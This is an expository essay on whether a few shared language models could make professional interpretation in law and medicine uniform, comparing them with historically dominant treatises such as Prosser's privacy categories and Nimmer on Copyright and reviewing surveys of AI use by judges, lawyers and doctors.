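# Language models as a shared secondary authority, and the risk of uniform interpretation

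## Secondary authorities and the worry about language models

A secondary authority is a work, such as a legal treatise or clinical handbook, that explains or summarises the primary sources of a field and that people consult for guidance but are not obliged to follow. In the last few years many lawyers, judges and doctors have begun to ask the kinds of questions they would look up in such works to a large language model, a program trained on a very large collection of writing to generate text. A handful of companies make the models that most people use. If a whole profession takes its explanations from these models, its members may come to give the same answer to questions on which they used to differ, much as some fields once settled on a single treatise.

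### Primary and secondary authority

Law distinguishes fairly sharply between primary authorities, the statutes and court decisions that state the law, and secondary authorities, the treatises, encyclopedias and journal articles that analyse it. Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2018), a guide for students, explains that a court may find secondary authorities persuasive but never has to follow them.

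Suppose a statute gives the buyer of defective goods a remedy only if the buyer complains "within a reasonable time". The statute is the primary source. A treatise on sales law collects the decisions applying those words, sorts them by type of goods, and offers a rule of thumb that allows days for fruit and perhaps months for a machine whose fault shows only in use. Judges don't have to accept the rule of thumb, but many will because it saves them from reading two hundred cases.

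A treatise's influence comes largely from that sorting. *Oh, the Treatise!* (Danner, 2013) quotes the US appeals judge Harry Edwards, who described the classic treatises as works that "create an interpretive framework", arrange the legal authorities inside it, and so show judges and practitioners what the law requires. The legal historian T.F.T. Plucknett thought a treatise could impose its principles on the courts "by its sheer intellectual weight". The weight of a given treatise depends on its reputation.

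Medicine has a similar arrangement. A randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, is a primary source. One trial might find, for example, that a blood thinner prevented strokes in patients under 75 but caused some serious bleeding. A handbook would condense that trial and a dozen others into a few lines on who should get the drug and at what dose. The parallel is imperfect because a statute is the law, whereas a trial is only evidence about a drug. The law librarian Berring (1994), in *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe*, pointed out that lawyers are unusual in believing that some texts are the final answer. In most of the humanities and social sciences, a search turns up nothing more binding than prevailing views and rival camps. A doctor who doubts the handbook is closer to that position, and can go back to the trials, but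 none of them settles the matter by its own authority.

A contested question is one on which competent professionals who know the same sources reach different answers. Examples are whether six weeks was a reasonable time for a farmer to complain about seed that failed to sprout, and whether an 85-year-old who once had a stomach bleed should take a blood thinner. A question can be hard without being contested. Working out a filing deadline through four amendments to a statute may take an expert all day, but two experts who do it properly will arrive at the same date.

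More effort does not always settle such questions. Schwartz (2026), a California judge, explains in *The art of judging in the era of AI* that standards such as reasonableness or good cause leave room for judgment, and that there is no correct formula for weighing several factors against one another. Two judges can apply the same law conscientiously and disagree. Berring notes that legislators may also leave a statute vague on purpose, to win the votes of colleagues who disagree with one another. A reading is an answer to the question of what a text, rule or body of evidence means or requires, and a contested question has more than one defensible reading.

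Professionals already use language models to choose between readings. Corbo's *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2026) recounts a 2024 insurance case in which the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Ordinary meaning, the test many US courts apply first, is what a legal text would mean to an ordinary speaker, and judges usually consult a dictionary to find it. Callister (2024) expects lawyers to shift their trust towards such systems, partly because the systems process so much legal text so easily and partly because their conversational, human-like design invites trust. The conference paper *Generative AI and Finding the Law* reaches a similar conclusion but adds that a model's answers lack permanence. Critics can quote and attack a passage in a treatise because the text stays the same, whereas a model's answer appears once, to one reader,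 and may be different the next day.

### How a language model produces an answer

The program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then adjust each list based on the others, so that "bank" has different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculations depend on internal settings that the developer fixed in advance by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of writing and adjusting the settings after each error. Sharp (2026), a senior English judge, gives much the same account in *Without Fear or Favour* and draws a warning from it: "Fluency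 is not truth and coherence is not judgment."

In preference tuning, which comes afterwards, human or automated raters compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the answers more helpful and better organised, but may also make them less varied. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that next-token prediction already favours common patterns over rare ones, and cite evidence that tuning on human preferences further reduces variety of style.

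In an idealised case, 70 per cent of the writing on a contested question takes one view and 30 per cent takes the other. A model that reproduced those proportions would give the minority view to three users in ten, while a model that always gave the most likely answer would give it to none. Real models lie somewhere between, and a good answer may set out both views.

Many products add retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question so the model can base its answer on them. Callister regards this as more reliable than generation alone, since the response incorporates actual legal texts. But someone still has to decide which documents come first, so the system does not present the sources neutrally. Slaw's *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, a column in a Canadian online legal magazine, raises the possibility that developers use hidden instructions to make a research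 tool favour certain precedents and secondary sources.

One model can serve a whole profession because nearly all the work of building it happens once. The developer can then run identical copies for any number of users, who all consult the same settings. The same model can also answer a lawyer's question about late complaints and a cardiologist's question about blood thinners, whereas a treatise on sales law is no use to the cardiologist. Sharp is concerned that courts could come to depend on a few proprietary systems that their owners update without the courts noticing.

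### The worry as it is put for courts

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a 2026 Slaw column on AI-assisted judgment writing, argues that if many judges start from drafts written by AI tools, their language, ideas and arguments may converge on the tools' tendencies. Canadian judges may not delegate their decisions to AI, but some ask a tool to summarise the facts of a case or synthesise the relevant law, and part of that text may end up in the judgment. The judge gradually shifts from writing the judgment to editing a machine's draft. The common law develops through judges reasoning in different ways, so the column warns that such convergence would leave it fewer ways to develop.

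Formal rules against delegation do not solve this problem. Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 that, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), permit generative AI for certain supporting tasks but not as a substitute for reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberating. Summarizing looks like a supporting task, but a model that writes the summary determines what the judge notices first.

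The columnist accepts that some conformity in judgments is good. Precedent and conventions about how to write constrain judges, readers have criticised judges who decorate their decisions with pop culture, and the column cites a dissertation by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan in favour of more standardised reasons. The columnist objects to where the conformity comes from. If judges converge, they should do so around values the legal community has considered, but a model's habits are by-products of training data and commercial choices. By contrast, sentencing in England and Wales, which Sharp describes in the same speech as her warning about AI, is standardised in a way that people can see and argue with. A public body drafts sentencing guidelines, consults widely, revises them and publishes the result, and courts must follow them unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice.

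The columnist also thinks that a judge who edits a machine-written decision runs a much greater risk than one who asks for help with a difficult sentence, and that tools built for judges may turn out to be better than general-purpose ones.

Schwartz describes a related danger, which she calls "discretion flattening", that can arise even when the AI makes no error. The AI finds the right authorities, summarises the facts correctly and recommends a reasonable outcome, but the judge, reading a polished analysis, loses sight of the other outcomes the law would have allowed. She anticipates the objection that a forceful brief does the same thing, and answers that people tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from a machine. A better answer may be that briefs come from opposing sides, and from different lawyers in every case, so their distortions partly cancel out across a court system.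 A model's bias on a point can recur in every courtroom where a judge consults it.

The evidence so far does not include a measurement of judgments. The Slaw column relies on comparisons of human and machine essays, and on one set of more than 140,000 legal memos in which ChatGPT systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the side of the defence. These are reasons to suspect convergence in courts, but they do not show it. Steph Swierenga, a reader of the column, suggested in the comments tracking how varied the citations in judgments are and how similar the texts of comparable decisions are, and comparing both with the years before AI drafting.

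### Wording, arguments and conclusions

That test would detect similar wording and citations, which are only part of what people mean when they say that everyone is starting to sound the same. Wording, arguments and conclusions can converge separately. Two judgments can share whole paragraphs on the meaning of "reasonable time" and find for opposite parties. Two doctors can both withhold a patient's blood thinner, one because of an old stomach bleed and the other because the patient keeps falling.

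Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Argument Collapse* that essays by different models shared their main arguments far more often than human essays did, while the overall split between supporting and opposing essays stayed fairly close to the human one. Because that split is a total over many debates, it cannot show whether the models disagreed within any single debate.

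Homogenization is a loss of variety in a set of texts or judgments, whether or not the quality of each changes. It can affect wording, arguments or conclusions. Interpretive monoculture is the narrower case in which most members of a field interpret contested questions the same way because they rely on the same source. Agreement alone is not a monoculture, since doctors also agree when the evidence is overwhelming. Shared arguments matter even where conclusions differ, above all in law, because later courts reuse the reasons given in earlier cases.

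People can also confuse effects on a single text with effects on a whole set of texts. *The convergence paradox* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which access to AI led to stories that were individually judged more creative but were more alike. Both results can hold because variety is a property of the set rather than of any single story.

The same can happen with judgments. Suppose a hundred judges each have to decide whether the farmer complained in time after six weeks. Without help, sixty would call the complaint timely and forty would call it late, but all of them consult one model and follow its answer, "timely". If that is the better reading, forty decisions improve and none gets worse, but no judge has written down the case for "late", so a higher court that later wants to reconsider has less to work with. If it is the worse reading, the number of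 wrong decisions rises from sixty to a hundred, and no contrary decision is left to reveal the mistake.

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers using the same algorithm, or algorithms so similar that their errors coincide. If they use different and at least partly independent methods, it is a polyculture. In formal models of monoculture, a tool that is more accurate for each individual user can lower the overall quality of decisions once everyone adopts it, and Corbo applies this result to law.

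### The claim as a chain

The worry has five steps, each of which can fail independently of the others. First, professionals consult a small number of models. Second, the models answer contested questions alike. Third, these answers change what professionals conclude. Fourth, the common answer becomes entrenched, so that later professionals find it hard to abandon. Fifth, the field is worse off as a result.

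Professionals may not consult language models much on contested questions, or may use many different ones. Schwartz thinks courts can no longer treat the matter as hypothetical, but also writes that most judges do not use AI extensively in deciding cases. Even heavy use of a few models would not produce uniformity if their answers varied with the phrasing of the question or from one model to the next. Any finding of agreement needs a null model, an assumption about how often independent respondents would have agreed anyway. On ten yes-or-no questions, two people tossing coins would agree on about five, and two well-informed people perhaps on seven, so two language models that agree on eight may be only slightly more alike than two well-informed people.

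Similar answers may also leave conclusions unchanged. A judge who has made up her mind and wants a clearer paragraph will take the model's wording but keep her own reading. Or the answers may change conclusions only until an appeal court rejects the common reading or a company replaces the model with one that answers differently. By contrast, Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' patterns into their own writing and thinking, and so reinforce them. Such a loop could affect prose style without affecting how people read statutes.

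Uniform interpretation does not automatically cause harm either. It lets people predict what a court will do and keeps two farmers with the same seed and the same delay from getting opposite results, so a field of law could go through the first four steps and improve.

The claim requires all five steps to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any single step. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a one in three chance. The argument could most easily do without entrenchment, because a bad reading that every court shares for two years and then drops still harms the people who lose their cases in the meantime.

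## How dominant treatises made fields read alike

Courts have several times let one secondary authority settle contested questions, and the records show how it happened. In the oldest case below, emperors ordered the courts to do this.

### Rome and Bologna

By the early fifth century, a Roman judge with a hard case faced several hundred years of writing by jurists, legal experts whose opinions carried weight in court but often conflicted. On 7 November 426, the emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III sent the Senate of Rome a decree that historians call the Law of Citations. Bassano's *Introduction historique au droit* reprints its opening, which confirms the writings of five jurists: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Gaius and Modestinus. Where the five disagreed, the judge had to follow the majority. If they split evenly, he had to follow Papinian, and he could choose for himself only if Papinian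 had written nothing on the point.

An advocate could also rely on a jurist whom one of the five had cited, but Watson points out in *The Law of Citations and Classical Texts in the Post-Classical Period* that this required comparing manuscripts to confirm the wording. The five were exempt from this check. *From the Law of Citations to Justinian's Digest* calls Julian the greatest jurist of his age, yet his work was subject to the check, which placed him below Gaius and Modestinus. The decree also excluded Paul's and Ulpian's notes on Papinian, so judges lost an expert check on the jurist whose opinion broke ties.

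In a note to his history of Rome, reproduced by the online library CCEL, Edward Gibbon asked whether a judge had to follow Papinian or the majority against his own conscience. He answered that a legislator could give even a false opinion "the validity, not of truth, but of law". Rome is therefore an extreme case, because a work that judges must obey is no longer strictly a secondary authority. The arrangement lasted about a century. Between 530 and 533 the emperor Justinian's commissioners cut the jurists' writings down to the fifty books of the Digest and readmitted the notes on Papinian, so judges no longer needed to count how many jurists supported each view.

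When teachers at Bologna took up Justinian's books again, they wrote explanations, known as glosses, in the margins and contradicted one another freely. The Ames Foundation, which publishes work on legal history, dates these glossators to 1100–1300, with Accursius as the last of them. In the thirteenth century he condensed their notes into a single set. No decree backed his work, but copyists wrote it around the Roman text, so anyone who opened the law saw his gloss too. A later maxim held that courts do not recognise what the gloss does not recognise. Many courts stopped using passages of Justinian that had no gloss, although they were as much Roman law as the rest. The maxim probably makes practice sound more uniform than it was. Later commentators kept arguing, and in the sixteenth century humanist scholars attacked the gloss by going back to the Roman text.

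### Prosser's four kinds of privacy

Historians can follow the development of American privacy law almost year by year. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in an article that the common law already protected a "right to be let alone", but they did not list the wrongs that would violate it. Judges identified those wrongs case by case. They upheld claims over photographs in advertisements, wiretapping and, in Kentucky in 1927, a sign announcing that one Dr Morgan owed $49.67. By 1940 courts in twelve states had accepted the right, and two more states had statutes.

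*Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010) traces how William Prosser turned the privacy cases into a list. Prosser was the leading American scholar of torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can claim damages. His 1941 treatise sorted the cases into three groups: intrusion on a person's solitude, publicity given to private information or to a name or likeness, and commercial use of someone's identity. In 1953 he added "false light", publicity that misrepresents a person without necessarily defaming them, based on about half a dozen cases. His famous 1960 article, *Privacy*, drew on more than three hundred decisions but mostly restated what he had already published.

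The scheme's early success then helped it spread further. In 1964 the New Hampshire Supreme Court adopted the four categories in *Hamberger v. Eastman*, citing Prosser's treatise. In 1967 Prosser cited *Hamberger* in his casebook for students as judicial authority for them. He was also drafting the privacy sections of the second Restatement of Torts, which appeared in 1977, five years after his death. The Restatement is a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, writes for courts. Most courts now take their definitions almost word for word from it or from Prosser's other works.

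The list left out some alternatives that were still open to courts. In 1920 Nebraska's highest court had reasoned that a doctor who betrays a patient's confidence may owe damages, and in 1930 Georgia's had recognised a claim against a hospital that leaked a photograph of a deformed child. Prosser knew of such cases and cited some of them, but he treated breach of confidence as a separate matter. English courts instead rejected the American privacy torts and built breach of confidence into a broad protection, starting from an 1849 decision about Prince Albert's etchings that Warren and Brandeis had also used. So lawyers could have read much the same sources differently and still produced workable law.

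Edward Bloustein objected in 1964 that Prosser had split up a single interest, human dignity, which all four privacy torts protected. Prosser replied in his treatise that any further kind of privacy invasion was so far "a matter of the personal penchants of professors rather than court recognition". That was a fair description of the case law, but by then the courts were taking their categories from Prosser, who was himself a professor.

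Richards and Solove conclude that Prosser stopped privacy law from developing. Courts developed at least four privacy torts in the decades after 1890, counting a celebrity's right to control publicity separately, and have created none since he died. The timing fits, but Prosser was not the only cause. In 1964 the US Supreme Court began applying the constitutional guarantee of free speech to civil suits over publication, which would have slowed privacy law whoever had written the treatise. But free speech doesn't explain why courts kept to his four categories. When Minnesota's supreme court first recognised a right to privacy in 1998, it accepted three of Prosser's torts and rejected the fourth, false light, so it still worked within his classification even though it disagreed with part of it.

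### Nimmer and the copyright statute

Prosser was organising judges' decisions, but a treatise writer has no less to do in copyright, which has a detailed statute. Bartow (2014) shows why in *A Restatement of Copyright Law as More Independent and Stable Treatise*, using the example of a woman who commissions a portrait of her dog. Section 201 of the US Copyright Act treats "the person for whom the work was prepared" as the author of a work made for hire, which seems to describe her. But a definition in section 101, which section 201 does not cite, limits commissioned works made for hire to nine categories, and a painting fits none of them. She would have to buy the copyright separately, and under section 203 the artist could take it back after about 35 years. After working through these sections, she would still have to read the court decisions.

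*Nimmer on Copyright* spares lawyers much of this. Melville Nimmer published it in one volume in 1963, and by 2013, under his son David, it had grown to eleven. That year, Bartow searched Westlaw, a legal database, and found 3,018 citations of Nimmer in federal courts, against 215 for Paul Goldstein's rival treatise and 194 for William Patry's. More than 3,500 court opinions have cited Nimmer, according to the publisher's page (LexisNexis, *Nimmer on Copyright*, 2023).

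Many of those citations are ornamental. In *Harper & Row v. The Nation*, a 1985 case about a magazine that printed extracts from an unpublished memoir, the Supreme Court's majority cited or referred to the treatise twenty times and the dissent six times. Bartow remarks that almost any position on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, can find support in it. One borrowing mattered a good deal, though. The statute lists four factors for judging fair use and doesn't rank them, but the Court adopted Nimmer's statement that the effect on the market was "undoubtedly the single most important element". Melville Nimmer, as a lawyer for a media company, had filed a brief arguing that the magazine's copying was fair, but the Court ruled that it wasn't.

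A district judge in *Silvers v. Sony* (2001) relied on the treatise even more heavily. He had to decide whether someone who had acquired only the right to sue over an infringement, and no share of the copyright, could bring the case. The treatise said yes and cited one decision. The judge noticed that this decision hadn't settled the point but followed the treatise anyway, and the first reason he gave was its standing as the leading work.

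Higher courts later undid these readings. The Supreme Court retreated from the ranking of the fair use factors in 1994, and an appeals court reversed *Silvers* in 2005. Courts had also mostly rejected the treatise's view of who counts as a joint author, until one appeals court called that view "heretical" and then adopted it. The Supreme Court's 2013 decision in a dispute over imported textbooks had no support in any of the three major copyright treatises, as the dissent complained. Nimmer's dominance was strongest over judges who had no particular reason to look further.

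### Why one book wins

Bartow (2004) argues in *The Hegemony of the Copyright Treatise* that treatises steer copyright law because they explain it in far plainer language than Congress or the courts do. Whoever makes a field easier to understand gets to choose much of what people understand about it. The Law of Citations similarly made the five jurists easier to rely on by exempting their works from manuscript checks.

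Access matters as well as clarity. Nimmer had been in print the longest and was available on Lexis, one of the two big legal databases. Patry's treatise was on Westlaw, the other, but Goldstein's seemed to be available electronically only through an expensive service that few lawyers were rumoured to subscribe to. So the fourteen-to-one gap between Nimmer and Goldstein partly reflects how easily lawyers could get each treatise.

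Citing the dominant work is also the easiest choice to defend. A judge who cites Nimmer doesn't have to explain why, because thousands of opinions already cite it. In *Golan v. Holder*, the Supreme Court even cited the treatise rather than the congressional record for what Congress had done to a provision on foreign works.

A classification can hide alternatives without anyone arguing against them. Stefancic and Delgado (2012), in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, first published in 1989, argue that indexing tools ease a lawyer's work but confine thought to predetermined channels, making reform hard even to imagine. Wheeler (2021), in *An Introduction to “Critical Legal Research”*, identifies these tools as library subject headings, the main index of legal periodicals and the West digest, which sorts US decisions by topic. Under Prosser's headings, the claim of a patient whose doctor told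 her employer about an illness would seem to belong under "public disclosure". Her lawyer looks there and finds that telling one employer isn't public enough. The old claim for breach of confidence survives as an exception, but it helps her only if her lawyer notices it. Stefancic and Delgado offer an argument about how such tools work but don't count the claims that lawyers missed. Wheeler reports that in a 2007 follow-up they found many of the same constraints in computer research, even though it lets lawyers search the full text of decisions.

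Repetition by courts does the most to make a reading last. Until a court adopts a treatise's reading, a lawyer can argue that the professor is wrong. After *Hamberger*, a New Hampshire lawyer who argued that Prosser was wrong was also disagreeing with the state's highest court. In *Silvers*, only a district judge had adopted the treatise's rule, and it was rejected on appeal within about four years. By 1964 Prosser could report that courts in thirty-one states recognised some or all of his torts, which was too much precedent for a single appeal to overturn.

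### What the treatises gave

Historians who criticise these works usually credit them with a great deal too. Richards and Solove think Prosser gave privacy law order and legitimacy it had lacked. He made it a regular part of first-year courses, and most states came to recognise a right that had been a curiosity. Plaintiffs in 1970 knew far better than plaintiffs in 1930 what they had to prove. A looser scheme might have left the law more room to grow, but it might also have persuaded fewer courts to recognise a right to privacy.

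Teaching and treatise writing supported each other. Danner recounts that Joseph Story published the nine treatises for which he is known after joining the Harvard law faculty, and that the legal scholar Roscoe Pound thought the best early American treatises came from teachers who had to organize their ideas for critical students. Predictability mattered even more in a country with dozens of separate court systems. Time's article *Law's Harmonizer* credited John Henry Wigmore's 1904 treatise on evidence with keeping American courts from diverging on local precedent. Pallante, in *Saluting Nimmer on Copyright*, recalls relying on Nimmer's treatise as she developed as a copyright lawyer, and keeping the volumes within reach of her desk when she headed the US Copyright Office. The historian Lawrence Friedman was less enthusiastic, but allowed that the big treatises gave masses of cases "some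 kind of coherence, real or imaginary".

### Rivals and decline

Contract law had two great treatises. Samuel Williston's appeared in 1920 and worked down from general principles to rules. Arthur Corbin's followed in 1950 and built its rules up from the cases. One of their disagreements was over when a judge may look beyond the words of a written contract. In a 1968 California case, a contractor had promised to cover "all loss, damage, expense and liability" from a repair job, and part of a turbine then fell and damaged the customer's own equipment. Under an approach like Williston's, such plain words would settle the matter. The California Supreme Court sided with Corbin and let the contractor try to show that both parties had meant to cover only harm to outsiders. New York's courts have stayed closer to Williston.

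So the question stayed open, and a lawyer has to find out which approach a given state follows. The rivalry also narrowed the debate, because people now tend to argue about the issue as a choice between two camps, but a court that wants to change its mind is much better off with two camps than with one. Having rival treatises is not enough by itself. Copyright had three major treatises and one of them received most of the citations, whereas both contracts treatises had real followings.

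Having a committee write the guide may not help either. Bartow proposed a Restatement of copyright as a more independent guide than Nimmer, but *Weighing Treatises v. Restatements* (2015) gives an example from contracts in which a section of the second Restatement directly contradicts the first. The committee members wanted the law to change, so they wrote the change in, and a court then cited it. This is much the same loop as Prosser's, although a committee's change is at least easier to trace.

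A single reading loses authority when a higher court or a legislature rejects it, but the treatise as a form declined more slowly and for more reasons. In a 1981 history that Danner summarises, A. W. B. Simpson described how American treatises rose with Story in the 1830s, peaked with Williston, Corbin and a few others, and then faded. One cause was the growth of American law reports from about 800 volumes in 1848 to 8,208 in 1910, which made it hard to present the cases as a coherent set of principles. Lawyers instead looked for precedents that matched their facts, first in digests and later in databases. Publishers had also commissioned so many hasty treatises that in 1889 a Supreme Court justice complained that most were mere digests of decisions.

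Simpson attributed the decline of the treatise mainly to legal realism, whose followers doubted that doctrine explains how judges decide. If judges state their principles only after reaching a decision, a book that arranges those principles loses much of its point. John Langbein makes the same connection in an essay in Cadmus and Mignanelli's collection, *New Perspectives on the Legal Treatise*. Realism can't be the full explanation, because Corbin was a realist and wrote a treatise himself, and other countries with realist movements went on producing them. Simpson later wrote that treatises were "alive and well" outside American law schools. Even within the United States, citations to Nimmer kept rising long after professors had lost interest in writing such books. Scholars and practising lawyers can evidently lose faith in a form at different times, and practitioners and judges kept the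 leading treatises dominant.

### Treatise and model compared

In HeinOnline's *An Interview with the Editors of New Perspectives on the Legal Treatise* (2026), Femi Cadmus and Nicholas Mignanelli say they think the treatise will survive language models because it offers lawyers "reliable human expertise" and a stability that tools built on such models often lack. They are promoting a book on the subject, but the difference in stability is real. Its effect on the risk of uniform reading is less obvious.

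A treatise has a named author, so readers who know his views can allow for them. Prosser's suspicion of privacy law is plain from the last pages of his 1960 article, and anyone who read them could ask whether it influenced his narrow categories. Readers often fail to make this allowance. Bartow points out that a treatise seems detached because its only visible purpose is to explain the law, although its editor may have an economic interest in certain readings and need not disclose it. Readers have even less information about the source of a language model's reading, because a company produced the model and no identifiable person chose that reading. However, no model has Prosser's reputation, and a court would find it awkward to rest a decision on one openly.

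That awkwardness weakens the analogy where it matters most. Treatises became law through citation, and judges who use a model rarely cite it. Judge Newsom's open use of ChatGPT was unusual enough that people wrote about it. If no opinion attributes a reading to a model, the reading can't build up a line of authority under the model's name, but it can still enter the case law as the judge's own view, which makes it harder to trace. Bartow could search for citations of Nimmer and count them, but no equivalent search exists for opinions in which judges used a model without mentioning it.

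The fixed text of a treatise entrenches a reading but also exposes it to criticism. Bloustein could answer Prosser's scheme point by point, and the appeals court in *Silvers* could identify the sentence that had misled the district judge. A model's transient answers give critics no fixed text to examine, so an appeal can overturn one decision without correcting the source of the same reading in fifty others. Dated editions also help critics by recording changes, such as Prosser's move from three categories in 1941 to four by 1955. An unannounced update to a model leaves no such record, but it could correct a bad reading everywhere at once. By contrast, the Nimmer treatise still defended its ranking of the fair use factors in 2013, nineteen years after the Supreme Court had backed away from that ranking.

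Variation between answers is the best reason to expect less uniformity from models. If one model's answers to the same question varied as widely as professional opinion does, a field could rely on that model and keep its disagreements. But some of that variation would be of little use. Williston and Corbin disagreed for reasons that a lawyer could learn and argue about, while two outputs may differ only because of a random draw. Asking a model several times also would not make up for a lack of independent opinions. The Law of Citations had judges follow the majority of five jurists, but a judge who follows the majority of five answers from one model is relying on a single source.

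Tailoring an answer to the facts may instead make decisions more uniform. A treatise writer states a general rule, and the reader has to apply it. The farmer's seed falls somewhere between fruit and machinery in the rule of thumb, so two judges who both trust the treatise can still decide differently. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines generative interpretation, the practice of having a model interpret a contract or statute. A judge who does that in the farmer's case can get an answer about this seed and this delay, which may remove the room for disagreement that even a dominant treatise left in applying the rule.

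## How many professionals consult the same few models

Researchers can learn little about the use of language models from citations, so they ask professionals which tools they use, or obtain usage records from the companies that run those tools.

### Federal judges

The best evidence on judges comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the US federal courts. Of the 112 who answered, about 62 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily.

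Of the twelve tools listed in the questionnaire, the AI research features of Westlaw, the legal database, were the most widely used, by 38.4 per cent of respondents. ChatGPT followed with 28.6 per cent, and CoCounsel, a legal assistant, with about 21 per cent. Only 8 per cent had used Lexis's AI tool. Among judges who use a tool at least weekly, Westlaw leads ChatGPT by about three to one. Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and CoCounsel, so one company supplies the two legal tools that these judges use most. One respondent, who was not yet allowed to use the AI on Lexis or Westlaw, wanted to because it could be trusted to find real cases. Another described a clerk who experimented by asking an AI platform for a memo and found that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

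Linna says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample gives "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges. However, the researchers invited judges at random, and 390 of them did not reply. If the 112 who did were a random sample, the 62 per cent who reported using AI would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The missing replies create more uncertainty. If none of the 390 had used AI, the true figure for the full sample would be 14 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't establish the true figure within that range. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, while those uneasy about admitting that they use it may have been less likely.

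So the survey is good evidence that a fair number of federal judges use AI, but weak evidence for any exact percentage. It is weakest for the appeals courts, whose interpretations bind other judges, because only six appeals judges replied.

Fifteen respondents also gave inconsistent answers, saying first that they used one of the listed tools and later that they did not use AI in their work. Judges may not know how much their staff use AI. About 40 per cent said that their staff used it for legal research, compared with 30 per cent who did so themselves, and the researchers think judges are more likely to underestimate their clerks' use than to overestimate it. One judge did not use AI but had a spouse who did and who passed on the findings.

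### Practising lawyers

Lawyers seem to use AI more than judges do, and they favour different products. In *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026), 62 per cent of attorneys reported using AI, up from 30 per cent two years earlier. Of those users, 63 per cent used ChatGPT, or roughly 39 per cent of all respondents, and 30 per cent used Westlaw or CoCounsel. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) cites another survey of legal professionals in which ChatGPT's share was 66 per cent.

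Other surveys found wider use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70 per cent of law-firm attorneys used AI at least once a week and 47 per cent used it three or more times a week, up from 27 per cent in 2025.

The business platform 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in the autumn of 2025. According to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), 69 per cent used general-purpose tools for work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* reports that 42 per cent used tools made specifically for lawyers. Such a steep rise may partly reflect a change in who answered, and lawyers with no interest in AI have little reason to answer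 a survey about it. Still, surveys by a state bar, two legal news services and a software company all found that most of the lawyers who responded use AI.

### Doctors

OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature and gives references, has spread unusually fast in medicine. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, note that health professionals pay nothing for it, so it doesn't face the cost barrier that seems to have held back Goldstein's copyright treatise.

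Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study of OpenEvidence's usage records, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the number of people using the service each month rose from 355 to 703,265. Over that period, about 950,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent it 270 million queries, of which 51.9 per cent concerned clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence and that 556,200 of these users were doctors. That is about half of the licensed doctors in the United States, who number a little over a million.

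Figures for current use vary more. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports a company estimate that 40 per cent of doctors use OpenEvidence, while Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, puts the share at two thirds. In a statement reprinted in MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone*, the company claims that most practising US doctors use it every day. The JAMA figures make that hard to believe. If doctors made up the same share of users in June 2026 as over the whole period, about 410,000 of them used it at least once that month, which is close to the company's lower estimate of 40 per cent.

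OpenEvidence (2026) also announced in a press release that doctors in an experiment by Stanford and Harvard researchers had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined. The 101 doctors worked through real clinical cases, and one group could use any tool they liked. By OpenEvidence's account, that group used its product in 22.3 per cent of their responses and all other external AI tools in 19.8 per cent. OpenEvidence therefore accounted for about half of the group's AI use, but the doctors used no external AI tool in at least 57.9 per cent of responses.

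In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, asked doctors which tasks they used AI for, not which products they used. Summarising medical research and standards of care had become the most common use, reported by 39 per cent of doctors, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Clinical handbooks serve the same purpose. The survey's headline figure of 81 per cent for AI use includes 9 per cent who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72 per cent reported an actual use. All these figures rely on doctors' own accounts, which no one checked against records.

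Doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their own field. Nonalgorithmic reports that these made up between 35 and 88 per cent of questions, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. A cardiologist may notice a doubtful answer about blood thinners, but an emergency doctor is much less likely to notice one about a rare skin disease.

### Product, model and documents

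These figures all count products, but a product's name is a poor guide to whether two professionals rely on the same source. A product is the website or app a professional opens, together with its hidden instructions and search method. It uses a model to write the answer, and many products also retrieve documents for the model to use. Two professionals can share a product, a model or a set of documents without sharing the other two.

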